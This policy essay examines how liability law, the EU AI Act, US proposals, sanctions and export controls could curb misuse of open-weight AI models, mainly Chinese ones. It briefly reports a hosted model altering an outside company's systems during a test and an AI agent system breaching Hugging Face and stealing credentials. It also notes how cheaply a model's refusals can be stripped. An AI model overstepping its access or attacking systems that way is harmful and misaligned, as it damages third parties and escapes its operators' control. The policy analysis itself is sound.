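In early 2025 DeepSeek's chatbot app, which stored users' conversations on servers in China, became popular around the world. Three data protection authorities acted against it:

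- **Italy.** On 30 January the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The company had told it that European law did not apply, because DeepSeek did not operate in Italy.
- **South Korea.** In February DeepSeek suspended new downloads on the regulator's recommendation. The regulator later found that the company had sent personal data abroad without users' consent. Downloads resumed in late April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.
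- **Germany.** In June Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, after DeepSeek had not complied with her request to withdraw it or follow European rules on data transfers.

The Korean regulator had leverage because DeepSeek wanted Korean users, and the German regulator turned to app stores with large European businesses. These measures and the Italian order did not affect the weights of DeepSeek-R1, which stayed on Hugging Face under a licence that lets anyone use them. An Italian could download the model the day after the order and run it at home. The regulators' complaint would not have covered this use, because a private copy sends no conversations to China. A government worried about what the model itself can do would need a different law, and probably a different company to enforce it against.

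### A European defendant for a foreign product

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, a victim need not pursue a manufacturer in China or California. Inside Privacy notes that member states have until 9 December 2026 to change their own laws to match. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from:

1. the importer, meaning whoever first supplies the foreign product commercially on the EU market;
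2. the manufacturer's authorised representative, a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for it;
3. if neither exists, a fulfilment service provider, which handles at least two of storage, packaging, addressing and dispatch.

A victim who can't identify any of these can ask the distributor to name one. The distributor becomes liable if it doesn't name one of them, or the distributor that supplied it, within a month.

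These rules suit physical goods better than freely downloadable model weights. A European company that sells access to a Chinese model under the developer's name could well be its importer. If a user downloads the weights from the developer's page on an American site, there may be no importer. The site stores the weights and sends them to users, but a court might not count that as warehousing and dispatch. Like the rest of the directive, these rules would help the diabetic patient in the earlier example far more than the bank's customers.

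An importer that pays the victim can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. It is in a better position to do this than the victim is, because it can demand a guarantee before agreeing to sell the product. But the directive does not require importers to carry insurance, and a small importer might go bankrupt before paying the victim. Member states may then use compensation schemes, preferably ones that are not publicly funded.

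The time limits make some allowance for the time it can take to trace a liable company. A victim has three years to sue, starting when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company's identity. Her right to sue normally ends ten years after the product went on the market.

### What the AI Act requires of model developers

The EU's AI Act regulates developers, which it calls providers, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Its rules on general-purpose models cover models that can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts offering a model for download as a way of placing it on the EU market, so these rules can apply to a foreign developer that only publishes weights.

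As a guide, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning it could do serious harm across the EU. Open models have fewer duties, but only below that threshold.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Qualifying open model | Any model with systemic risk |
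|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is abroad | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on use. The licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer may not make money from it. Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't meet these conditions because it requires large hosts to negotiate separately.

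When the exemption frees a developer from appointing an authorised representative, regulators have nobody in Europe to contact. Victims may also have nobody there to sue, because the Product Liability Directive defines an authorised representative broadly enough that it might include one appointed under the AI Act.

A strong model can fall below the compute threshold. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters the model uses per token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V3, one of the best open models when it came out in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk if its abilities match those of the most advanced models. A provider whose model crosses the threshold has two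 weeks to notify the Commission, and may argue that the model's abilities do not match those of the most advanced ones.

These rules have applied since August 2025, and according to the National Law Review, the 2026 Omnibus did not delay them. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

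If a developer has no European assets, a fine is about as hard to collect as a court judgment. The duty to report serious incidents is also less useful for open-weight models, because a developer without usage logs may first learn of an incident from news reports.

### When an integrator or modifier becomes the provider

A developer can try to avoid the AI Act by explicitly excluding the EU in its licence. A company that then builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider instead, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. That company would have to document training it had no part in, so a careful company would probably choose another model.

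Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier can't know the original compute, it can set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. A modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for its own changes.

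This test misses the removal of a model's refusals, the modification that matters most for misuse. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, some 17,000 times less than a third of 10²³, and removing refusals usually takes less text. So someone who makes a cautious model willing to help with hacking would not normally become its provider. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could decide otherwise.

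Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining the compute threshold with an assessment of whether the change adds or increases a risk. A company that met the test would become both the provider under the AI Act and the manufacturer under product liability law. This test seems better than compute alone, although it requires a judgment about risk that a hobbyist may be unable to make.

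The directive's own test already considers risk, but where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial only if the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee it. A developer that predicts people will remove its model's refusals may therefore make it harder to hold those people liable as manufacturers.

Most integrators will not be the model's providers or manufacturers, but they decide what data it receives and whether it can act without a person's approval. The AI Act's stricter duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, would bind them most. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus moved these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They start in August 2028 for AI inside medical devices, though medical device rules already apply.

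American law mostly reaches integrators through government contracts. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that every restriction on Chinese models that Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. One law required the removal of DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days. A company that sells to both the government and the public may find it simpler to drop such a model everywhere.

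### The American proposal to make hosts liable

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (July 2026) reported that in 2025 the White House had considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation had blocked the order, along with several other restrictions.

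The release of Kimi K3 revived the idea, and in early September Sharma listed a hosting order among the measures the administration was reportedly weighing. The administration had left open models out of its voluntary review of advanced AI. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) described the administration's approach to Chinese models as "far from resolved". Congress has considered milder legislation that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). As of early December, there is no public report that President Trump has signed a hosting order.

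The reported terms don't define a breach. If a host were liable only for intrusions into its own service, the order would protect its customers but do nothing for a bank that one of those customers attacked. If it were liable for everything customers did with the model, few companies would offer one. No host can honestly guarantee that a model is secure, so the order could amount to a ban. A president also can't normally create a new right to sue by executive order, so victims might still need Congress to act.

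The proposal would also treat two equally dangerous models differently if one came from China and the other from the United States. A duty to take reasonable care with any model would avoid this and give hosts a standard they could meet.

### MacCarthy's case for reviewing every model

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, would base the duty on what a model can do instead of where it comes from. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that publishing a model's weights is a business decision and does not make the model safer. Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a security test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor. MacCarthy thinks it would make no sense to require less testing of the successor just because its weights will be published.

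The review would cover every sufficiently capable model, before and after release. A model that failed the review would be illegal, since the review would otherwise have no force. The government would enforce the ban through sites such as Hugging Face and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Critics say that testing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat a hosted model's safeguards by fine-tuning or distilling it. This reply is weak because a hosted model's provider can refuse or monitor fine-tuning on its servers, and distillation means training another model. A better answer would be to test each open model with its refusals removed, since a criminal would remove them. More models would then fail, which makes the drawbacks of a ban more important.

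Reviewing a foreign model seems feasible. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that British and American institutes published their joint test of Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July, a week after the hosted launch and four days before Moonshot released the weights. That left time for a warning, though no American authority could have forced Moonshot to wait. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* adds that China already screens models, including foreign ones, before companies can offer them to the public there. That screening mainly concerns political content, but the precedent makes it harder for Beijing to object to a review in principle.

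### Surviving copies and lawful users

A ban can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and sites in other countries may keep offering them. MacCarthy accepts that offshore hosts are the real gap, but argues that a ban would push dangerous models to the margins, as laws against guns and child abuse images do. MacCarthy would also seek China's cooperation, and notes that the two countries already work together against online scam centres.

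How much a ban would achieve depends on the size of the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at 4 bits each it needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory. Most people would have to rent machines to run it, and a cloud provider could refuse to host it. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the model LameHug used, needs about 16 gigabytes at the same precision and fits on a good gaming computer. A state hacking group can buy the hardware for either. Enforcement through hosts would therefore mostly keep amateurs away from the largest models, which is useful if those models would give amateurs dangerous new skills.

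Lawful users such as DoorDash would bear much of the burden, because they are the ones who would obey. MacCarthy's ban would affect fewer companies than a ban on all Chinese models, since it covers only models that fail. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful.

### Hugging Face and the needs of defenders

The best evidence that defenders need such models comes from the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. An AI agent system got in through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and access keys, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's staff analysed the attack with GLM-5.2 after hosted models had blocked the work. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that running the model on its own machines also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

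Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that one of the OpenAI models behind the intrusion was unreleased, and that the company had reduced the models' safeguards for a test. A ban on dangerous open weights would not have prevented the attack, but it might have denied Hugging Face the tool it used to investigate.

Uren concludes that an outright ban on foreign open-weight models makes no sense. The incident supports the narrower claim that defenders need a capable model they can run themselves and that won't mistake them for attackers. An equally capable American open model would have worked just as well. The provider of a hosted model could also have approved Hugging Face's security staff in advance. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advises defenders to choose and check a model before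 an attack.

A law could follow that advice by letting approved security teams keep restricted models. Large companies would probably apply, but a small firm might not realize it needed one until it was under attack. The review could also easily reject GLM-5.2 because it refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks, even though Hugging Face needed a model that would handle attack code.

### Duties on the institutions under attack

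After the bank breaches of autumn 2026, South Korea's financial regulator focused on the firms. Of the 555 firms inspected, 130 were deficient. Park lists their common problems as missing security updates, poor oversight of systems that manufacturers no longer supported, a lack of round-the-clock monitoring, and weak login and permission controls on external systems. Shin Jin-chang, the regulator's secretary general, called it "deeply troubling" that firms still failed to meet basic requirements after repeated warnings. The regulator plans a wider review of the sector and measures to make chief executives and boards more accountable.

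Legal economists call the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider", and argue that the law should often make that party pay. When hackers exploit a known flaw in a bank's software, that party is usually the bank. Installing an available update costs it little and stops any attacker who relies on that flaw, with or without AI. Neither customers nor DeepSeek can update the bank's servers. The regulator can enforce a duty to install updates without knowing who the hacker was or which model they used.

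The inspection results don't prove that better security would have stopped these attacks. Even if all 16 breached firms were among the 130 with deficiencies, only about 12 per cent of that group suffered a known breach. Comparing the group's breach rate with that of the other 425 firms would show whether the deficiencies mattered, but the regulator has not published how many of the breached firms were in each group.

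Holding executives personally accountable could lead boards to spend more on security, but it could also discourage companies from looking for breaches. Park notes that the count of affected firms could rise further as companies continue to check their systems. Some would check less thoroughly if the chief executive could lose the job over any breach. Penalties for missing updates and late reports would be safer than penalties for having been hacked.

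Courts can hold several parties liable for the same loss, so holding the bank responsible does not excuse the hacker or the developer. But the bank may be the only one that pays, because it can't recover anything from an unidentified hacker, and a claim against DeepSeek would probably fail for the reasons given earlier. If so, the developer has no financial reason to take more care, even if changing one model before release would have cost less than improving security at hundreds of firms.

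The bank may not remain the cheapest cost avoider for long. Stricter duties on banks would do little against attacks like those GLM-5.3 built from unreleased Firefox fixes, because a bank can't install an update it hasn't received. Software makers could help more by delivering fixes faster, and model developers by testing, before they publish a model's weights, whether it can build such attacks.

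## Sanctions, indictments and trade restrictions as deterrents

A bank that installs software updates may stop an attack, but the attacker loses little and can try the next bank. Governments therefore also try to deter harm by penalizing the people who cause it, and sometimes the developers whose models they use.

### Punishment and denial

Deterrence means discouraging an act by changing what someone expects to result from it. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial. Punishment means threatening a penalty after the act, such as prison or a frozen bank account. Denial makes the act less likely to succeed, so fewer people think it is worth trying.

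A government has to identify an operator before it can punish them, but it can restrict a developer knowing only whose model was used, and it can improve its defences without knowing either.

Weak attribution makes punishment a weak deterrent. Suppose a hacker expects to gain G from a break-in, expects to be punished with probability p, and would count the punishment as a loss of S. A purely self-interested hacker would hold back only if p × S were greater than G. Of 18 suspected overseas attacks on South Korean financial companies since 2024, 16 remain unsolved. At that rate, if every identified attacker went to prison, p would be one in nine, and S would have to be more than nine times G. If only one in ten of those identified lived somewhere that would arrest them, S would have to be more than 90 times G.

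Few hackers make this calculation, but the likelihood of getting caught does seem to matter. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of decades of research on crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence.

| Measure | What the government has to know | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Public naming | The group or state behind the attack | Embarrassment, and a warning to other targets |
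| Indictment | The person | Risk of arrest when travelling |
| Financial sanctions on an operator | The person or group | Frozen assets, and fewer people willing to pay them |
| Seizure | Which servers or domains the attacker uses | Lost tools and time |
| Entity List | Who the developer is | Harder access to American supplies |
| Procurement ban | Whose model it is | Lost government business |
| Chip controls | Where the developer is based | Slower training of the next model |
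| Better defence | Neither the operator nor the model | Fewer successful attacks |

### Measures against operators

An indictment works best when the suspect lives in, or travels to, a country that will make an arrest. Uren describes several cases against Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young English-speaking hackers whom the US Justice Department links to more than 100 intrusions and over $100 million in ransoms. In July 2026 a British court sentenced Thalha Jubair, 20, and Owen Flowers, 18, to five and a half years each for breaking into the network of London's transport authority. Finland arrested another alleged member and extradited him to the United States. Uren hopes the arrests will reduce the group's activity for a while.

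Some offenders are hard to deter even in countries where the police can reach them. Allison Nixon, an expert on juvenile cybercrime whom Uren cites, says the FBI doesn't arrest minors and that teenagers with little sense of the future are difficult to steer away from crime. The South Korean bank hacker may be 19, so the threat of prison might have done little to deter him even if he had expected the police to find him.

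Officers of a foreign intelligence service usually can't be arrested unless they travel, as Xu Yanjun did. In July 2018 the US Justice Department charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers over the hacking of the 2016 election, some of them from the unit that Western governments identify as APT28. None has stood trial in America. Seven years later Ukraine's response team linked APT28 to LameHug. The charges evidently didn't stop the group, though nobody can say whether it would have done more without them.

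Financial sanctions freeze a person's assets and forbid others to deal with that person. They probably matter less to a salaried officer with no money abroad than to a criminal who needs to collect a ransom, because a company that pays a sanctioned group may be breaking the law. A seizure, such as the one that took QScan and QTRouter offline in August 2026, works mostly by depriving the group of working tools. It does so even if no one is arrested, but the group can build new ones.

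### What studies have found

The best-known evidence on state-linked hacking is *Red Line Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye. It reviewed 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests, and 262 network compromises since early 2013. Successful compromises fell sharply from the middle of 2014, shortly after the United States indicted five Chinese military officers. In September 2015, with American sanctions looming, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets for commercial gain.

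The decline began about a year before that agreement, so the agreement can't have started it. The indictments might have, but Xi was also reorganising the military and cracking down on officers who hacked for private profit. FireEye thought that these reforms, public exposure and American pressure had all contributed. It could count only the intrusions it detected, so some groups may have been just as active but harder to detect. The improvement didn't last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China was well outside the terms of the agreement.

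Studies of ordinary criminals are better designed. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) examined services that knock websites offline for a small fee, using five years of attack measurements and a statistical model that allowed for trends and seasons. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks. Taking down a single service reduced attacks only briefly, but an FBI operation in December 2018 that combined many takedowns with arrests cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

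In February 2024 British and American police seized the servers of LockBit, then the leading ransomware group, and in May they named and sanctioned its alleged leader. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis reported that payments to LockBit fell by about 79 per cent in the second half of the year. Total ransomware payments in 2024 fell by 35 per cent, to about $814 million. The seizure, naming and sanctions came too close together to separate their effects using these figures, and better backups may also have helped victims refuse to pay.

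No public study appears to isolate the effect of indictments or sanctions on state-linked groups. Governments usually act when attacks are at their worst, so some decline would often follow anyway. Exposed groups also tend to replace their tools, so analysts may lose track of them for months and mistake their apparent absence for restraint. A fairer test would compare exposed groups with similar unexposed ones over the same period, though it would still miss undetected attacks. The existing evidence is stronger for disrupting an attacker's infrastructure than for naming people whom no court can reach.

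### Measures against developers

Once the Commerce Department puts a company on the Entity List, suppliers need a licence to send it goods, software or technology covered by American export rules, and licences are hard to get. The listing doesn't stop the company from publishing model weights or Americans from downloading them. It hurts a developer only to the extent that the developer depends on American supplies.

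Financial sanctions would be harsher, because they would block a developer's property in the United States and bar Americans from buying its hosted service. But the main American sanctions law exempts informational materials, and two federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Model weights released for free might also qualify, which is one reason to doubt, as Sharma does, that a ban on downloading them would be lawful.

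A procurement ban protects the systems it covers. Sharma recounts Congress's December 2025 order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems. The order was a mild punishment because a developer earns nothing directly from people who run its free weights. It may have hurt DeepSeek's reputation among some private customers, but it wouldn't affect an attacker who uses DeepSeek.

The administration has also hesitated to list more developers. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025. A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting Chinese military and intelligence operations. By June 2026 the administration still hadn't added them, for fear of raising tensions with Beijing.

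That fear has some basis. In June 2026 China restricted exports to ten American companies, including two rare-earth producers and several defence contractors. According to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026), the commerce ministry described the restrictions as a response to the United States adding companies to a separate list of firms with alleged military ties.

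In late July, after the release of Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Uren thought it seemed certain that some Chinese technology companies would join the list. As of early December, there is no public report that Commerce has listed Moonshot or DeepSeek, or that the Treasury has sanctioned either. Commerce did list seven Southeast Asian entities on 23 November in a case about diverted chips, among them Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Model developers have less reason to believe Washington's threats against them the longer it goes without acting on them.

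### Zhipu on the Entity List

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is the natural test case because it has been on the Entity List since January 2025, when the Commerce Department said it was advancing China's military modernisation. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business, because it had itself mastered the core technology of large models.

It later published GLM-5.3. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called this the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. In September 2026 an American AI company reported that the model could build complete attacks on software flaws by itself, at about the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

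The listing therefore did not stop Zhipu from building or publishing a dangerous model. It didn't cut off the company's funding either. Zhipu recently raised billions of dollars in a share sale, according to Sharma. The listing may still have slowed the company down, and nobody knows what Zhipu would have released with unrestricted access to American chips.

The listing was badly designed as a deterrent to careless release, though that was never its stated purpose. The accusation concerned military links, so Zhipu had no reason to think that a safer GLM-5.3 would get it off the list. Because Zhipu was already on the list, the threat of being listed also could not deter it from releasing a more dangerous model.

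Moonshot, by comparison, was under threat of listing but not yet listed, and it reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. The threat of a penalty may influence a company more than a penalty already imposed. But two companies are very little evidence, and Moonshot may have been responding to Chinese regulators or to its own safety staff.

### What export controls can still do

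In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

Khawam begins with a control on hosted models that took effect at once. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for customers worldwide, which no developer could do with a model whose weights had been published.

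American export rules generally don't cover information that is already public, and the United States has no authority over weights that a Chinese company uploads from China. The remaining points of control for a foreign open-weight model are the computers needed to train it, the large machines needed to run it, and the sites that distribute it. Just Security adds that controls on open models do little to prevent domestic misuse. Requiring American developers to check who downloads their weights would end open access but wouldn't stop an American criminal from misusing them.

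The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres targets the training of AI models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres abroad now need a licence to provide companies headquartered in China with "significant" computing power from advanced American chips. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The only attribution the rule requires is identifying where a company is headquartered.

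Early reports suggest that it may bite. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with both companies:

- Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. The chip rule could push the launch into early 2027 or later.
- Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

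Anonymous sources may exaggerate, but companies rarely gain by telling investors that their next product is late. A longer gap would give defenders more time to fix flaws before anyone could use an open model to exploit them.

Zhipu nevertheless released GLM-5.4 four days after the rule took effect. The model builds on an existing one with 750 billion parameters, and Zhipu says a new design lets it match models three or four times larger. If that is right, chip controls may push developers towards smaller models that are just as capable, which criminals can run more cheaply.

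The longer-term effect depends largely on China's own chip industry. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict enforcement, together with an end to licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, would double the American lead in installed computing power in 2027, from 6 to 12 times what Chinese firms can use. By 2030 the lead would be 17 times if Chinese chip production goes badly and 5 times if it goes well. Rhodium thinks Washington will probably settle on a policy between strict enforcement and a deal with Beijing.

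Chip controls slow careful and careless developers equally, so they give developers no incentive to make safer releases. They also don't remove the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

### Threats about copying

Most American threats in mid-2026 were about distillation, not victims. The White House accused Moonshot of copying American models, and Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reads Bessent's warning as a trade argument. MacCarthy, who wants safety rules for open models, also says the restrictions officials were floating would be retaliation for alleged distillation.

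The accusation of copying may well be true. The House Committee on Homeland Security reports that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. But a penalty deters only the conduct that triggers it. A developer punished for copying can respond by copying less or by hiding it better. The penalty gives it no new reason to test a model with its refusals removed, or to take out the model's hacking skills before publication, because a reckless release doesn't increase its risk of punishment.

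The deterrence theorist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat works only if it comes with an assurance that complying will prevent the punishment. Someone who is told to stop or be shot must believe that stopping will save them. Chinese developers have no such assurance, because the US government has not said which safety precautions would keep a company off the Entity List.

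Fighting distillation arguably reduces harm anyway, because if a developer copies its model's hacking skills from American models, blocking the copying leaves its next open-weight model weaker. Uren reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, like Dean Ball, thinks people overstate the effect of distillation. But one of The Business Times' sources said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had helped delay GLM-5.5. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed Zhipu through denial, using technical defences that required no accusation, whereas the Entity List did not slow it.

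By November, the argument also included harm to victims. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks. His remedy was still to stay ahead rather than to penalise unsafe releases.

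A government could aim its threat at harm by warning that it may list any company that publishes a model above a stated level of hacking ability without an independent test, and that a listed company can get off the list by accepting one. Any government could apply the same terms to any developer. South Korea, for instance, could apply them to public contracts with both Meta and Alibaba.

### China's draft export controls

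A developer's own government is best placed to influence it. In July 2026 Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). They also discussed tougher penalties for the theft of AI technology, so the officials had motives besides protecting foreigners from misuse.

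On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export control catalogue. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. The commerce ministry said these tools could endanger national security and "the common security of humanity" if non-state groups obtained them. South Korea or Ukraine might raise a similar concern about an open-weight model.

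Large general models would be restricted if they met any of three conditions, as 荣智慧 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

The draft's exceptions matter more for open weights. It exempts technology that is already public, including the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. New open-source releases would get automatic licences almost as soon as the developer files the form. The controls also exclude access through apps and hosted services. The draft would therefore restrict a private transfer of weights to one foreign company more tightly than open publication.

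Interim rules already require exporters to register some transfers. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing within a week, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. Registration evidently didn't delay them, but it gives Beijing a record of who published what and a way to intervene later.

Much would depend on how officials classify a general coding model that can also write malware. If they treated it as malicious-code technology, they could block a future model like GLM-5.3. If they looked only at size, a 750-billion-parameter model would fall well below the limit. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) gives 15 November as the end of the public consultation, and no final version appears to have been published by early December.

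Beijing's public statements support both openness and control. In a July speech, Xi called for encouraging open source and sharing, but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the government has not decided how to balance the two. The commerce ministry says the draft export controls target no country and that most AI technology will remain free to export, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) and Xinhua. Developers also have commercial reasons to stay open. Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, said in November 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now" if people were to use the company's models.

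### Talks between Washington and Beijing

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. In November they agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. They were further apart on regulation. Trump warned that rules could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

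An incident channel would suit open-weight models in one respect, because a request for help needs less proof than an accusation. After an attack, a government could send China the hash of a recovered model and ask that a Chinese reseller keep its logs, the developer test the output for a watermark, and police look for a suspect. It would not have to claim that Beijing was responsible, or even that the operator was Chinese. China could make the same requests after an attack that used Grok or an American open-weight model.

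The 2015 agreement offers some precedent for cooperation. It included a hotline and a promise to answer requests for help with cybercrime, and The Washington Post reported that Chinese police had arrested a few hackers at American request shortly before the summit. But Beijing faced a credible threat of sanctions at the time, so cooperation and punishment may work better together than alone.

It is unclear whether the new channel will handle ordinary crime, and South Korea and Taiwan are not part of it. The House chairmen would rather share threat information at home and set rules with allies. That is easier to arrange and would help defenders recognise an attack sooner, but allies can't order a reseller in China to keep its logs.
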